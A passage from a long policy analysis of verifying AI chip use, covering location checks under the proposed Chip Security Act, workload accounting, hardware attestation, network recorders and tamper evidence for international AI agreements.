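The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America.

There is good evidence that verifying chips' locations is feasible. Grunewald told Transformer that the method already had commercial uses and that a demonstration for AI security had succeeded on Nvidia's H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft. Semiconductor Engineering's trade-press article *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the main approaches as relatively mature.

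The objection that location checks are untested is fairer. Alphabet tracks its own chips in its own buildings and wants the system to work. A demonstration on H100s doesn't show how the check would perform on hundreds of thousands of chips in many countries, including chips whose owners want it to fail. This uncertainty is a reason to run the trial period CSET proposes, but not to abandon the idea.

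Nvidia may also be more confident in private than its industry association is in public. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical measures with him. According to Newsroom America's report of his account, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his description. Foster said he hadn't asked them why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

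Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But he is a former particle physicist who has designed chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that the necessary technology was readily available. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, also reports that Nvidia accepts it can verify location with software.

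In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not tell Reuters at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A year later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had developed and deployed the tool "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

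Nvidia can therefore probably track its chips to some extent. But Fleet Intelligence is a tool for customers who want to monitor their own fleets, and a smuggler has no reason to run it unless required to. Huang's statement gives no figures for how many diverted chips it has found.

### Back doors and kill switches

Nvidia has publicly objected on grounds of security more than feasibility. The company wants no back doors (hidden access), kill switches (remote disabling) or spyware in its chips. The title of the R Street Institute's article, "Building an Attack Surface", expresses a similar worry that any new channel into a chip gives hackers something to attack.

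Requiring location checks could also make chips harder to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20 in mid-2025. The regulators cited unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, and they mentioned the American proposals for tracking. Buyers elsewhere could have the same suspicion, even if the required check only measured a delay.

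Supporters reply that the Act doesn't require anything of the kind. The CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits what a chip does outside a permitted area. The group's material on the bill also presents on-site audits as an alternative for data centres that are cut off from outside networks.

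The supporters are right about the text of the Act. A chip has to respond to a ping, but it can keep working even if the response is unsatisfactory. The new software would still need careful security testing, since a badly written update could introduce a new weakness.

The opponents have a better case if they mean that tracking could lead to remote control later. Foster intends to introduce stricter legislation in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The early IAPS paper also suggested that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted locations. Neither idea is in the Chip Security Act, and Congress would have to vote on Foster's separately. But a foreign buyer deciding whether to rely on American chips for the next five years could reasonably consider these plans.

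### The remote user and the workload

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't show who controls it or what it is running, which better engineering wouldn't change. Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider illustrates the problem. If the chips are in Japan, as their licence presumably requires, they would all pass a location check while a Chinese company used them.

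Location checks could make such rentals more common, since a buyer who can no longer smuggle chips may rent them instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) already describes remote access through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. King's lower bound for Chinese rentals is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, so a perfect location check would still miss at least half of the combined total.

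The defence bill deals with remote access separately. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS's November rule already requires these licences for large Chinese customers, but a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than a law. A cloud provider can't use a ping to identify its customers.

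A ping reveals even less about the workload. The reply shows only that something holding the chip's key was switched on and within a certain distance of the server at that moment. A daily ping that takes 10 milliseconds occupies about a ten-millionth of the day. The replies would look the same whether the chip spent the rest of the day recommending videos or training a frontier model.

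## Checking that declared workloads account for the chips' time

Workload accounting can show that a company's chips weren't used for a large undeclared training run, which a ping can't show. A large run needs a great deal of chip time, and an hour that a chip spends on one job isn't available for another. If the verifier (the party checking the claim) knows about every chip the company has, and the company can show that permitted work filled nearly all of their time, too little remains for such a run. The party making the claim is called the prover. Here it is a company, but under a treaty it could be a government.

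Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) describes a procedure in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier check it, and then shows that "there are not enough chip-hours left for a violation". A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

### How much time a hidden run needs

Suppose a rule forbids undeclared training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and a company has 100,000 H100s. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed:

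chip-hours needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

The company's chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, so the run would take about 8% of their time. It could use 8,000 chips all year or all 100,000 for 29 days. If the company can't explain 10% of the chips' time, the verifier can't rule out a hidden run, but a run this size probably wouldn't fit if only 3% were unexplained.

The hidden run might need less than 8% of the year, because that figure assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilisation, it would need 4%. At the full 16-bit speed, which no real run reaches, it would need 3.2%. A cautious verifier would therefore set the limit well below 8%.

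Idle time also needs an explanation, since data centres typically leave 20–40% of their power capacity unused. A company could hide several runs by claiming that its chips were idle, so the verifier would need evidence such as power readings.

### Shavit's proposal

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early three-part system for checking training runs through the chips. Each chip would log a hash of the model parameters in its memory at random times. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it is infeasible to find a different file with the same hash. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and periodic copies of the model, called checkpoints. Governments would maintain a directory of who owns each chip.

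An inspector would then pick chips at random from the directory and read their logs. For each hash, the company would have to produce a transcript of the run that led to those parameters. One chip from a forbidden run would be enough to expose it. For a run lasting a year, Shavit's formula for the number of inspections simplifies to:

inspections per year = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − share of chips in the run × chance that a chip holds a snapshot)

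Here p is the desired probability of catching the run. Shavit sets it at 90% and assumes one snapshot every ten days on average, which gives a chip a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot after a month. Inspectors would need to examine about 60 chips a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP among 100,000 H100s, and about 24,000 a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

The formula covers runs of at least twice the legal limit, because snapshots from the first half of such a run look like those from a legal one. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 10²⁶ FLOP must therefore set the formula's limit to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

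Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, it would take 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks civilian nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. In mid-2026, the world's stock of AI chips reached about the total capacity assumed in the estimate. The estimate also assumes that every chip keeps a trustworthy log, but Shavit acknowledges that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features.

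### The 2025 reports

Two long reports in July 2025 developed the idea for agreements between rival states. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why compute is the thing to count. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to find. Their framework divides the verifier's task into four claims:

1. The declared work took place as described.
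2. The declared work complied with the rules.
3. Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

Workload accounting provides evidence that known data centres did no undeclared work. It fails if the declarations are false or some chips are missing, and a violator would look for the claim that is easiest to evade. A violator could also combine small violations, for instance by doing a third of a run on hidden chips, a third in unexplained time and a third disguised by false records. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting a stricter threshold for each claim than for the rule as a whole.

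They propose six layers of verification:

| Layer | Source of evidence |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs that the chips sign themselves |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running declared work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who choose to report a violation |
| Interviews | Staff who reveal a violation by accident |
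| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking |

Each layer is meant to cover all four claims, so that the others can compensate if one fails. The technical layers need equipment that developers have yet to build or test fully, but the layers that rely on people could start much sooner. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If 100 people knew of a violation and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. But a violator would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the chances would be neither equal nor independent. Baker and colleagues add that fewer people may know about a violation as AI takes over more of the engineering.

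In the other report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, from a group led by the University of Oxford, were less optimistic about the present. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations but could do so after five years of serious effort.

### Random checks

A verifier can't check every record, but doesn't need to. If a share f of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them independently:

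chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A company that hides the 10²⁶ FLOP run behind false records has to falsify about 8% of them. With 60 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.92⁶⁰, or 99.3%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with far fewer false records, in which 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing a company that falsifies one record in a thousand.

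The same run takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet, so the verifier has to make more checks:

| H100s in the fleet | Share of a year's chip time | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79% | 3 |
| 100,000 | 8% | 56 |
| 1 million | 0.8% | 579 |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI's H100e, end of 2025) | 0.5% | about 1,000 |

Even for the largest fleet, this is a manageable number. But the formula depends on several assumptions.

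A verifier who checks workload records at random could miss a hidden training run if the records cover different amounts of chip time. A company with 1,000 records could hide the whole run behind one enormous record, and 60 random checks would have only a 6% chance of finding it. The verifier should instead pick chip-hours at random and check the record that covers each one.

The company must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check, or it could prepare only those. The design by Cankaya and colleagues ensures this with devices on the cables that hash everything entering or leaving the data centre. The verifier later asks for the data behind randomly chosen hashes.

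Checks are seldom perfect, and if each one exposes a false record only half the time, 60 checks give a 91% chance of finding at least one false record, instead of 99.3%. The verifier would need 113 checks to reach 99%. Even with perfect checks, the chance from 60 checks falls to 91% if the company hides half the run in unexplained time, because it then has to falsify only 4% of its records.

The formula doesn't account for false alarms. If 1% of honest records fail a check by accident, an honest company has a 45% chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. A single failure should therefore lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

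### Re-running part of the work

To check a training record, the verifier repeats a small part of the run and compares the results. Shavit adapted the method from earlier research on proving who trained a model:

1. During training, the company gives the verifier hashes of its code, data and checkpoints.
2. The verifier picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
3. The company brings the real files to a facility that both sides trust, where a computer confirms that they match the hashes.
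4. The facility starts from the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The company would never hand over its model this way. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the computers while the company controls what information leaves. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties build and secure a neutral data centre together. Either arrangement requires the company to bring in its code. Scher and Thiergart see this as a major drawback because a government might guard such code as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

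The repeated run seldom matches exactly. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add them matters. With three significant figures, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total is then 1.01. Chips split long sums among many units working in parallel, and the order can differ from one run to the next. The verifier therefore accepts a small difference:

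distance between the re-run parameters and the declared ones < tolerance

The tolerance needs to be loose enough for honest companies to pass, but tight enough to stop a company from presenting slightly different work as the declared work.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. For inference, Baker and colleagues recommend recording the random seeds, rerunning whole batches of requests and using whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have recently adopted methods that give the same output every time. *DiFR* (2025) found that, even without exact repeatability, a verifier could detect subtle changes to a model's set-up by replaying the model's answers with the same random numbers. It did not test speculative decoding, a common technique in which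 a fast method drafts text for the full model to check.

The evidence for training is older and smaller in scale. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) obtained identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by recording how the first chip rounded its numbers. The largest language model it used was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has more than 5,000 times as many parameters.

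A misleading record can also pass the re-run. A company might join parts of two different runs and declare them as one, so that only the join is false. With 1,000 segments, 60 random checks would have a 6% chance of including the join. Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment in ways that take little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. Another test relies on models retaining their most recent training data best. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on these defences are limited and that someone may invent a new attack. On new attacks, Shavit argues that verifiers can keep some tests secret, because the company has to commit to its records without knowing all of them.

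### Repeated operations and efficiency

The verifier also has to convert declared work into chip-hours, which is difficult because some operations may be repeated. Recalculating deleted results, for example, can raise the number of operations from six to eight per parameter per token. Suppose a company says that declared training occupied 100,000 chips for a year. If the verifier allows for eight operations but the company performed only six, a quarter of that time is available for undeclared work, enough for three hidden runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An honest company that performed eight would be unable to explain a quarter of its time to a verifier who allowed for only six.

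One of Baker and colleagues' solutions is to count each necessary operation once and assume that the company worked efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Recalculating results then gives the company no extra time, but the result of the check depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumes 40% and the company secretly achieves 45%, the declared work leaves 11% of the time free, which is more than the hidden run needs. If the verifier assumes 50% and the company achieves only 40%, a fifth of its time looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help honest companies become more efficient. The problem is worse for inference, because utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware.

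The verifier could also use the chips' power use to estimate how many operations they performed, and limit how many of these can be repeats. The strictest limit would ban recalculation, which would make training considerably less efficient. Alternatively, the verifier could check that each job's pattern of power use matches what the declared work should produce. This would work well alongside the assumption of efficiency, since a faster method would probably change the pattern too.

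Companies could also exaggerate their work deliberately by declaring the same job twice or adding useless calculations to the code without running them. The verifier can search for near-identical jobs, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to catch.

These errors matter more in a large fleet. With a million H100s, the hidden run takes 0.8% of the year, so the verifier would have to know utilisation to within about 0.3 percentage points. Meta found that its Llama 3 training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day. Baker and colleagues accept that methods based on outside measurements suit rules that can tolerate significant error. For the largest developers, that error can currently be as large as a frontier training run. An unexplained 8% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would have been enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than three times the size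 of Grok 4's.

### Missing chips and scattered runs

The argument also fails if the chip inventory is incomplete. A company with 8,000 undeclared H100s could complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in a year, even if it fully accounted for its declared chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, about 80 times that amount, had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared chips from the scope of their design.

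Shavit proposes tracking each chip from the factory, since fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. That would work much better for new chips than for those already sold. Shavit expects older chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them. Their share of the world's compute will shrink, but 8,000 old H100s can still complete the same training run.

Exemptions create a similar gap. Some AI chips run climate models or other scientific work, so Shavit would exempt a fraction of chips until verifiers can reliably recognise training. Exempting a tenth of a 100,000-chip fleet would leave enough chip time for the whole hidden run.

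A company might instead declare all its work but split one large run into ten runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, each starting where the previous one stopped. The chip-hours would add up correctly, and no single run would exceed the limit. Shavit proposes that every run begin from random parameters that the verifier can reproduce. Developers often have good reasons to build on an existing model, so a practical version would let them name the earlier run and add its compute to the total.

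Spreading a run over many sites doesn't reduce the chip time it needs, but it can keep each site's share below the size at which monitoring begins. If sites with fewer than 1,000 chips were exempt, eight of them could provide nearly all the necessary capacity. Harack and colleagues assume that training across sites will become almost as efficient as training at one site, and conclude that small data centres need monitoring too. Scher and Thiergart would also limit the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions in text but couldn't exchange data with the others fast enough to help train a large model.

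Several companies could also split a hidden run among themselves. If ten companies with 100,000 chips each contributed equally, each would need to hide only 0.8% of its chips' time. Shavit proposes treating them as one large prover. The verifier would then need about 579 checks across the group, but would still have to account for each company's chip time to within a fraction of a percent.

### Training that looks like inference

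Companies will declare much of their chip time as inference, so a verifier needs to check that it isn't training. Training repeats the same cycle of steps, which can give a data centre's power use a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of training runs declared as inference, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to disguise them. Disguised runs were much harder to detect over a few minutes, but the method still caught most of them over a full day.

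*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a detector on measurements from a real chip rather than a simulation. The detector learned from recordings of the chip's electrical current during permitted work, then flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods containing forbidden training. But if the company secretly trains a model during those recordings, the detector can later miss the same activity without any warning. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, separate detectors on 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain.

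Distinguishing training from inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from them, so much of the training is inference. Re-running samples of the declared work is a better test here, because it checks what the chips computed instead of which category the work resembles.

### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train an equally capable model. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take an eighth as much three years later, which is 1% of what 100,000 H100s can do in a year. To detect that training run, the verifier would need about eight times as many checks and a much more precise estimate of utilisation.

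Shavit suggests gradually tightening the limits and expects the most worrying models to remain those near the frontier, which need the most compute. Baker and colleagues concede that no system can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They would use verification to oversee the newest models while governments and companies prepare defences. If the defences took too long, states could restrict chip production or large experiments on algorithms. This is a reasonable case for using workload accounting to gain time, but only if somebody builds the defences in that time.

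## Hardware that could record and prove chip use

Workload accounting is unreliable if a company can forge its records. Engineers have proposed making the records inside the AI chip, on a small separate processor beside it, or with recorders on the cables that leave the data centre. The designs differ mainly in whose hardware the verifier has to trust. Records from the AI chip are only as reliable as the chip's manufacturer. A separate processor can be simple enough for both sides to inspect. With recorders on the cables, each side can use its own electronics and check the other's.

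### Security features already in AI chips

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can sign statements about the code it is running. It also encrypts what it stores in memory, so the operator of the machine can't read it. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains how a check works. Gloria Z wrote the article during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and it doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. A check has four steps:

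1. As the machine starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the hash to a running record, called the measurement.
2. The verifier sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one that the approved software should produce.

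Each new measurement depends on the one before it:

new measurement = hash(old measurement, next piece of software)

Changing any piece changes the final result. A company could, for example, load a program that trains a model and reports the total FLOP used. The verifier would learn that this program had started, without seeing the model or the training data.

Someone still has to read the code, because a correct measurement doesn't show that the program does what the company says. The measurement also has to include every setting that affects the program. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and emphasised incomplete measurements as a source of vulnerabilities.

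The same machine could run a second program that the verifier does not know about. In Gloria Z's example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If 1% of that capacity went to an undeclared program, the program would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the stricter limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days. A TEE therefore has to be combined with workload accounting.

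Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders can't audit the hardware. Anyone can read published code, rebuild it and compare the hashes, but chip companies keep most of their designs and manufacturing processes secret. They also create the signing keys, and whoever controls those could sign a convincing report about a machine that never ran the approved code.

Gloria Z thinks most of the other known flaws can probably be fixed with enough testing and effort. The distinction seems right to me. A manufacturer can patch a software flaw, but a Chinese inspector would still have to rely on Nvidia's signature to know what an American developer had run. An American regulator might reasonably accept that signature. Open designs for security chips already exist, and some are used in products such as Chromebooks, but a published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

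### A processor on the chip's data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a separate device. In *Part II*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a "guarantee processor" that checks whether the AI chip's work follows an agreed rule, and a secure enclosure around the hardware that reveals or responds to tampering.

For strong guarantees, they favour putting the guarantee processor on the chip's data path, where it can read everything that enters or leaves. They call this an interlock. The verifier then has to trust the guarantee processor, but doesn't need to understand or trust most of the AI chip. The guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the design and let inspectors take random samples apart. It does its checks on site and releases only a signed certificate that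 the company has followed the rule.

A practical place for the interlock is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster and which operators can replace. The interlock would ideally encrypt the data it sends, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte. For an H100, the share of computing power needed is:

share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

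The fast links between neighbouring chips carry up to 900 billion bytes per second, which gives 3.4%. The slower connection to the wider network carries 128 billion, which gives 0.5%. Encrypting at the network card therefore takes far fewer resources, but the card has no direct access to what neighbouring chips send each other over the fast links.

### Counting FLOP across many chips

Petrie and Aarne work through the case of a rule that limits the total FLOP behind a model. Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so a simple running total would count the same work repeatedly. Their solution is for each interlock to keep a separate count for every chip that contributed to its data. It attaches this log to whatever it sends. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log and, for chips already there, keeps the higher count:

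FLOP behind a result = sum of the highest count received for each chip

The table compares this with a single running total, where the receiver adds the sender's total to its own.

| Step | Log at the active chip | Total from the log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
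| B sends its result back to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500, B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

The log needs 28 bytes per chip, or 28 MB for a million chips. That is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large run typically exchange.

A company could still try to disguise one large run as several smaller ones by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back as "training data", which would reset the count. To make this much harder, the interlock records a hash of all data from outside, and the company has to wait before using that data unless an auditor confirms where it came from. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP through ten smaller runs would take about two and a half years.

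The weak point is the count for each chip. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can get this count from the chip's performance counters, its instructions or its power use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the existing counters were meant for debugging and that firmware can access them, so a dishonest owner might be able to falsify them. The total also leaves out work that never influenced the final model, so it could be well below the figure under Casper and colleagues' accounting principles, which include discarded runs.

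Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. The prototype tests one source of evidence, but not the interlock. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Recorders on the cables

Adding equipment to existing data centres would avoid the wait for new chips. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from MIRI, turns the idea of hashing network traffic and checking random samples into a system that rival states could use:

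1. Recorders called network taps, placed around a group of AI chips, send their hashes to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the company a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
2. The company stores the traffic and keeps a list of the work it belongs to.
3. For each hash that the verifier picks, the company enters the matching traffic into an isolated computer room in its own data centre.
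4. At least three separate computer systems re-run the work and compare their results. The company trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. If the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because both rely on simple optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres, that contain no logic and that inspectors can check under a microscope. Cankaya has good reason to avoid shared chips, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

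The equipment must also keep the company from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Network messages contain some arbitrary numbers, which the company could use to encode information. Cankaya and colleagues would replace them with numbers that neither side controls. The company and the verifier each commit to a secret number, then reveal it, and the device compares the two bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. If the company chose 0110 and the verifier 1011, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control the result.

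Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre doesn't stop undeclared work inside it. It is meant to prevent the results from leaving unnoticed. The largest remaining gap comes from the small differences that can appear when the verifier re-runs a language model, because a dishonest company could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token. For a site with 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second:

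hidden data = 200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leak out in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every chip is serving users and that the company manipulates every answer. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage.

The system also suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can serve users on its own, and its traffic is mostly text. A large training run may need a boundary around the whole cluster, or recorders on the much faster internal links, which engineers haven't yet shown to be practical at scale.

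Memory wipes could make it harder to run hidden work. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it back to show that there was no room for anything else. *Memory Wipes* (samdorey) reports the first experiments on H200s by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Wiping one of Nvidia's newer GB200 systems is estimated to take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to fill. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes for each tray of chips. A monthly wipe would take up 3.3% of the machine's time with disks and 0.1% without them, but skipping the disks would leave somewhere to hide a model.

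Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the isolated room. They let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. Cankaya cites the zkLLM system, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. A hundred such chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. However, frontier models are much larger, and reproducing the rounding errors of real chips inside such a proof is still unsolved.

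Many of the parts for network recording already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 devices to record its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues report that such devices have handled 100 gigabits per second. By April 2026, their combined design had run only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, which is about 2,600 times slower than a standard 100-gigabit link. The simulation is evidence that the logic works, but not that the equipment could keep up with a data centre or withstand an attack.

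### Cost and readiness

The cost and time figures below are mostly targets or engineers' estimates rather than measurements.

| | TEE in the chip | FlexHEG interlock | Recorders on cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Which code started | That work followed a set rule | That sampled traffic matches declared work |
| Whom the verifier trusts | The chip's manufacturer | The makers and inspectors of the added processor and enclosure | Its own electronics and the guards at the site |
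| What leaves the site | A signed report on the code | A signed certificate | Hashes and short verdicts |
| Cost | Little new hardware | $10–100 million to develop, ideally 1–2% of data-centre cost to install | Target of under 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |
| Time to deploy | Available now for commercial use | 2–4 years if added later, 3.7–7.9 years if built into chips | Target of weeks or months, once the design is ready |
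| State of development | Commercial products | Prototype that measures power | Software simulation and separate components |

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are well ahead because companies already sell them for privacy. Nvidia's H100 has one, and Apple, Google and WhatsApp use TEEs in their private AI services. Using them for a large training run is harder. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia's early version covered only one server, and that Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical tampering. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that TEE support was still less mature on GPUs than on ordinary processors.

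Redesigning the leading chips to include FlexHEG might take one to four years, and the new generation would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old one in frontier development. Adding the equipment to existing servers would be faster, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the four development projects involved add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

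Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration network recorder to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Running the system at scale would cost more. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, they allow about 200 bytes of traffic per output token, which comes to 80 gigabytes per second at full capacity, or 2.5 million terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing a year's traffic would cost about $50 million, or 1% of the price of the chips at $25,000 each. Storage alone could therefore use up Cankaya's ideal budget, although the company could compress much of this traffic or keep it for less than a year.

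Ansari rates the feasibility of 20 oversight mechanisms on a four-point scale. The classification doesn't include network recording, but it covers most of the alternatives:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Physical inspections, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | Location checks by software, signed reports from commercial TEEs |
| Requires research and development | FLOP counting on the chip, FlexHEG, TEEs that could withstand a hostile state |
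| Speculative | Training runs that start only if several parties sign |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The ratings are one author's judgement of published work, not a survey of experts, and secret projects may be further along. But the pattern fits the state of the prototypes.

Ansari also argues that time is limited. On-chip mechanisms might take 1.5 to 4 years to develop and another four to spread, so work that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. Requiring such features is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated today, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough, but they are a good reason to fund the research now. They are also a reason to favour recorders on cables, which don't depend on replacing the world's chips. Ansari warns against laws that assume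 the immature mechanisms already work.

### Evidence of tampering

Perfectly tamper-proof hardware is probably unattainable, and Ansari argues that oversight doesn't need it. The right standard depends on the adversary. For companies and well-funded private groups, cheating should cost more than complying. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. The aim with states is therefore to ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as seals and inspections do at civilian nuclear sites.

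The formula for random checks supports this. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s tampers with the 8,000 it needs for a year-long hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors examine 300 chips at random. Even if each examination of an altered chip reveals the tampering only one time in five:

chance of at least one discovery = 1 − (1 − 0.08 × 0.2)³⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

This reasoning works only if the adversary has to attack chips one by one. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from states, because it could affect a whole production run. Inspectors comparing chips from that run might find them all identical. A thief who stole the manufacturer's key could likewise forge reports without touching any chips. Tamper evidence therefore works well against physical attacks, but it doesn't solve Gloria Z's problem of auditing the hardware.

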